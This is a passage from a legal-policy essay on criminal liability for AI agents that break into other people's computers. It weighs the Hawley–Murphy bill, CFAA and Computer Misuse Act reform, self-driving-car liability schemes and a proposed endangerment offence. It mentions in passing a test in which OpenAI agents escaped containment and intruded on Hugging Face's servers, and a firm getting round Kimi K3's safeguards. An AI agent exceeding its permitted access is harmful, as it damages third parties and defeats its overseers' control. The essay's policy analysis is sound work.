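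The developer clause is closer to negligence. A developer can be liable for something it "should have known" even if it never considered it, which is unusual for a federal crime. This knowledge requirement would exclude few developers, because an agent that writes software well can usually find flaws in it too, and every large AI company tests for that ability. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

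Safeguards for a hacking test differ from those for a product. OpenAI switched off its filters in July to measure what the models could do, so a court could hardly call the missing filters unreasonable in themselves. It would look instead at the isolation, the monitoring and the decision to carry on after earlier escapes. For the hotel owner's agent, the filters and standing instructions would matter most. OpenAI found that such precautions cut attacks outside the task by more than 99 per cent, which would make it harder for a developer to defend selling an agent without them.

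Stanciuc describes the developer's duty a little differently, as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which would be a much heavier burden. A company that protects a hospital's network wants a model that can find flaws before a criminal does, and a skilled model that stays within its instructions is no danger to strangers. It would be better for the bill to require developers to control what the agent does with its skills.

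It should also require a link between the failure and the intrusion. Suppose a developer forgets to install a filter for malicious e-mails, and its agent later guesses a password. The missing filter made no difference to the intrusion, so it would be unfair to convict the developer for omitting it.

Murphy wants executives as well as companies to be at legal risk. 葉 reports his view that senior managers might go to prison if their products cause damage. This would partly address the worry that prosecutors will blame whoever was nearest the accident, as they did after the Uber crash. An executive who sets the testing budget and the deadline has more influence over safety than an engineer who reads an alert. But a prosecutor would still have to prove the executive's own fault, and a chief executive may know less about a particular test than the engineer does.

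### The bill's prospects

Accounts differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said only that they had "announced" it, and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it. Nothing suggests that either chamber has voted on it. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the Act could not apply to the July test.

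Hawley is at odds with much of his own party. At the hearing, most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China, while the Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

The administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. In October, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports or a failure to take responsibility. But the threat of a lawsuit deters companies only if the victim has a good claim, and a company like Hugging Face would have trouble with most of the claims available to it.

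Some proposals would strengthen civil claims instead of creating crimes. Representative Lori Trahan has published a draft bill that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. According to LaCasse, Ohm suggested strict liability for serious physical injury or death, and a right for people to sue under the CFAA when an agent attacks them. Victims can already sue under the CFAA if they prove a violation, so the second idea would achieve little unless Congress also dropped, in these cases, the requirement that access be intentional.

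### Reform in Britain

The British government is reforming the CMA through its National Security Bill. The change ministers had promised earlier concerned people who hack on purpose. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, spoke of a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws in other people's systems, as long as they follow certain safeguards.

A defence of this kind makes no difference to the operator of a runaway agent, who lacks the intention and knowledge that section 1 requires and so does not commit the offence or need a defence. It could matter to a security firm that sends an agent to look for flaws in strangers' servers. The firm might rely on the defence if the agent finds a flaw and reports it. Parliament would need to decide in advance whether the firm loses that defence if the agent also copies the customer database, even though nobody at the firm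 chose to copy it.

Closing the gap that Mishcon de Reya identified after the July intrusion would take a different reform, such as an offence of recklessly or negligently releasing a system that damages other people's computers. The wording would have to cover losing control of a system as well as selling one. OpenAI never meant to release its research prototype, and the harm happened because the company failed to contain it.

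Parliament would also have to choose between recklessness and negligence as the standard of fault. An offence of negligence would be easier to prove against a large developer, but it would apply equally to a student who connects an agent to the internet without understanding it. English law punishes gross negligence when it kills somebody, but it would be a big step to extend that liability to cases where an agent copies a database.

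### Objections to an offence for agents

Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, doubts that amending the CFAA to cover these hacks would help. He told Johnson that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be "technology neutral". One practical reason for neutrality is that an AI-specific crime can treat similar conduct differently. Two researchers, one studying a worm and the other an AI agent, might each notice the same hole in their laboratory network and carry on regardless. If both programs escaped and each wiped a hospital's records, only the second researcher would be guilty of the new crime under the Hawley–Murphy bill, though both took the same risk and did the same harm.

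Defenders of the bill can reply that legislators often write special rules for dangerous things, such as cars and explosives. Unlike a worm, an agent can also find a way into a computer that its maker never thought of. This is a good argument for special precautions, such as keeping logs or reviewing risky steps, but a weaker one for a special crime, because the hospital's loss and the researcher's fault are the same whether the software is a worm or an agent.

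An agent-specific law may also become outdated quickly. The operator is easy to identify when a person gives one agent a task, but in the July test, a coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. If a law defines an operator as the person who instructs an agent, it may be unclear who operates an agent instructed by another agent. Congress could partly address this by defining the operator as whoever starts the chain, and by making the clause expire unless legislators renew it. Ohm recommended expiry for surveillance laws that name a technology. Expiry would carry less risk in the CFAA than he feared it would in other laws, because the ordinary hacking offences would remain after the special clause lapsed.

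Johnson points out that many people in the cybersecurity community already thought the CFAA too broad. Adding recklessness or negligence could make it much broader. The Act counts the cost of investigating an intrusion as loss, so an agent that looked at one private web page could cause thousands of dollars of "loss" if the owner hired consultants to investigate. A threshold of serious harm would exclude most such cases, as would the Model Penal Code's requirement that the defendant's conduct be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

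Researchers have particular reason to worry, since they remove safeguards to learn what a model can do. A small university group may not be able to afford the isolation that OpenAI can. If an ordinary mistake could lead to a prosecution, such groups might stop testing dangerous abilities and leave developers to assess themselves. An offence limited to people who saw an unreasonable risk would deter this testing less. It would also encourage the cheapest precaution, which is to disconnect tests that don't need the internet.

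Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to accommodate. Their developers can build in safeguards, but users can remove them. 葉 mentions that Mindgard, a British security firm, got around the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and had it produce dangerous information, including about cyberattacks. If a safeguard is reasonable only when users can't remove it, the developer clause might effectively ban publishing capable models.

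More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks such models are more likely to have the opposite effect. Congress should settle that disagreement openly, in a law about publishing models, rather than leave it to a jury deciding what "reasonable" meant after one bad accident. For the hacking offence, it would make sense to treat a person who deliberately removes an agent's safeguards as the one responsible for the modified version.

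### What happened with driverless cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the existing driving offences but changes who is responsible when a car drives itself. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. She is still responsible for things like insurance, and she must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so.

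A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the system instead. Regulators can order it to fix a fault, fine it or withdraw its authorisation, but it does not commit speeding offences as a driver would. The Act makes it a crime to give regulators false or misleading safety information or to withhold safety information, and the offences are more serious if somebody dies or is badly hurt. The government planned to have the whole Act in effect in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of it yet.

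France went further in using criminal law. Under a 2021 ordinance, a driver isn't criminally responsible for what the car does while an automated system is properly in control. If the car kills or injures somebody during that time, the manufacturer can be guilty of the ordinary offence of causing death or injury unintentionally. Prosecutors still have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, under the same article of the penal code that governs other offences of carelessness.

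Both countries relieved the user of blame and gave a company defined responsibilities instead. That would suit the hotel owner, who knows as little about her agent's inner workings as a passenger knows about a car's software. But the approach depends on officials approving a self-driving system before it goes on the road, because the approval identifies the company that will answer for it. AI agents mostly lack such a process. Nobody has to approve a booking agent, and a travel firm may have built it on another company's model, so it may be unclear which company should be responsible. A research prototype that never leaves the laboratory would fall outside such a scheme unless the law regulated tests as well as products.

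In 2021 the Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law discussed ideas for more general offences from an earlier review of the country's Penal Code. One offence would apply to anyone who made, altered or used a computer program so rashly or negligently that it put others at risk. Another would apply to anyone responsible for a dangerous program who failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

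These proposals apply whether or not a program counts as AI, which avoids a dispute over that definition. They could also apply to a badly written spreadsheet in a hospital pharmacy. The second proposal is attractive for agents that run for days, because it applies to people while they can still prevent the harm. It resembles the English rule in *Miller*, in which a squatter was guilty because he did nothing about a fire he had accidentally started.

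### Four designs compared

Legislators have four main options for dealing with runaway agents. The table applies each option to a failed hacking test, a lawful errand such as the hotel owner's, and the sales manager's instruction to get a competitor's prices "whatever it takes".

| Design | Failed hacking test | Lawful errand | "Whatever it takes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | No hacking offence, unless somebody learns of the intrusion and lets it continue | Usually no offence by anyone | The manager is guilty if he meant the agent to break in should it need to |
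| Make recklessness enough for the existing access offences | The testers are guilty if they took an unreasonable risk that they had seen | The owner is usually innocent; the developer's position depends partly on who "accessed" the computer | The manager is guilty if he saw an unreasonable risk of a break-in |
| Add a neutral offence of endangering computers | The testers are guilty if they took such a risk and serious harm followed | The owner is usually innocent; the developer is guilty if it ignored a serious risk that it knew about | The manager is guilty if he took such a risk and serious harm followed |
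| Add a duty for those who develop AI agents | The developer is guilty if its precautions were inadequate, possibly even if nobody saw the danger | The developer is guilty if the product lacked reasonable safeguards | The developer is judged as for the errand; the manager is unaffected |

The case for leaving the law unchanged is stronger than the gap might suggest. Hacking law already covers a person who orders an agent to commit a theft and a manager who lets an agent's intrusion continue. Regulators and civil courts can deal with much of the rest. The case is weakest when a developer knowingly takes a foolish risk and can easily afford the damages.

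Lowering the mental element would change the law for everybody, including people who don't use AI agents. Suppose a journalist finds an unlisted page on a company's website and suspects that the company didn't mean to publish it. If recklessness about permission were enough under CFAA (a)(2)(C), she might commit a crime by opening it. So might an employee who looks in a shared folder without being sure that it is meant for him.

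The amendment might also not work in Britain. The only access OpenAI intended was to its own test machines, so replacing "knows" with "is reckless" in section 1 of the CMA would make no difference unless Parliament also rewrote the requirement of intent. Section 3 would be easier to adapt, because the defendant need only do or cause an unauthorised act, but it covers only impairing computers, not copying.

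A duty for AI developers is the best way to tell companies what to do. Several American bills take this approach. One from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would create security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve evidence such as model weights (Office of Rep. Lieu). Such duties will need updating as agents change, which is tolerable for a technical standard that an agency can revise every year or two, but worse for a crime that carries a prison sentence.

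### A neutral offence of endangerment

Criminal law has long punished people for creating a danger, even when they didn't want anyone to be harmed. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. The Code also makes it a crime to risk a catastrophe with fire, explosives or other dangerous means, including the release of poison gas. Neither offence requires the defendant to have chosen a victim.

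British safety law is stricter. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks to health and safety as far as is reasonably practicable, and breaking this duty is a crime. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees because bacteria in a cooling tower might have escaped into the surrounding streets. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that anybody had breathed them in. The same Act might already apply if a company's badly run test put hospital patients in danger, whether or not an AI agent was the cause. The Act wouldn't protect Hugging Face's source code, because nobody's health was at risk.

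A computer offence on these lines could apply to a person who starts a process, or keeps it running, while consciously taking an unreasonable risk that it will enter other people's computers without permission. The person would be guilty only if the process did enter them and caused serious harm. This wording doesn't mention AI, and it would cover both researchers who ignored the hole in the laboratory network, as well as someone who lost control of a kind of program that doesn't exist yet.

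The important change is that access would become a result the defendant risked, rather than something he did intentionally, as the CFAA's main offences require. The prosecution would no longer need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, or establish whether the company or the agents had "accessed" them. It would instead need to show that a human saw a serious risk of such an intrusion and took it unreasonably. The offence would still not define the tool used.

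OpenAI would still have a real defence. Its staff had tightened their controls before they resumed testing, and an honest belief that this had solved the problem would count in their favour. A prosecutor would point to the earlier warnings and to how easily staff could have run the test offline. The court would then decide whether the staff behaved responsibly, which is a better question for a trial than whether they wanted to rob a company they had never thought about.

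The new offence should apply only when software enters computers it had no permission to enter. This would exclude accidents like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike's customers had agreed to receive updates, and contracts and negligence law are adequate for most accidents of that kind. The maximum sentence should also be lower than for deliberate hacking. Otherwise prosecutors could use the new offence to obtain the same punishment more easily.

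The proposed endangerment offence would make companies easier to convict. In Britain, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes a company liable for a senior manager's offence, but a manager who recklessly approves a test does not currently commit an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act. Under the endangerment offence, both the manager and the company would be guilty if serious harm followed.

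A defendant who never considered the risk would escape conviction, however careless he was. The agent-specific duties could help fill this gap. A regulator could require hacking tests to run without internet access unless there was a good reason to allow it, and fine anyone who broke the rule. A manager who had read the rule and ignored it could hardly claim that he had never considered the danger. Koops recommended much the same combination of a general rule with concrete ones. The general offence would still apply if the concrete rules went out of date.

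One country can't solve the whole problem by rewriting its own offences. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the cybercrime treaties only require states to criminalise intentional access. If Australia created an offence of reckless endangerment and the United States did not, Australian prosecutors could investigate the next intrusion into a Medicare server but would probably be unable to extradite the people who ran the agent from the United States.
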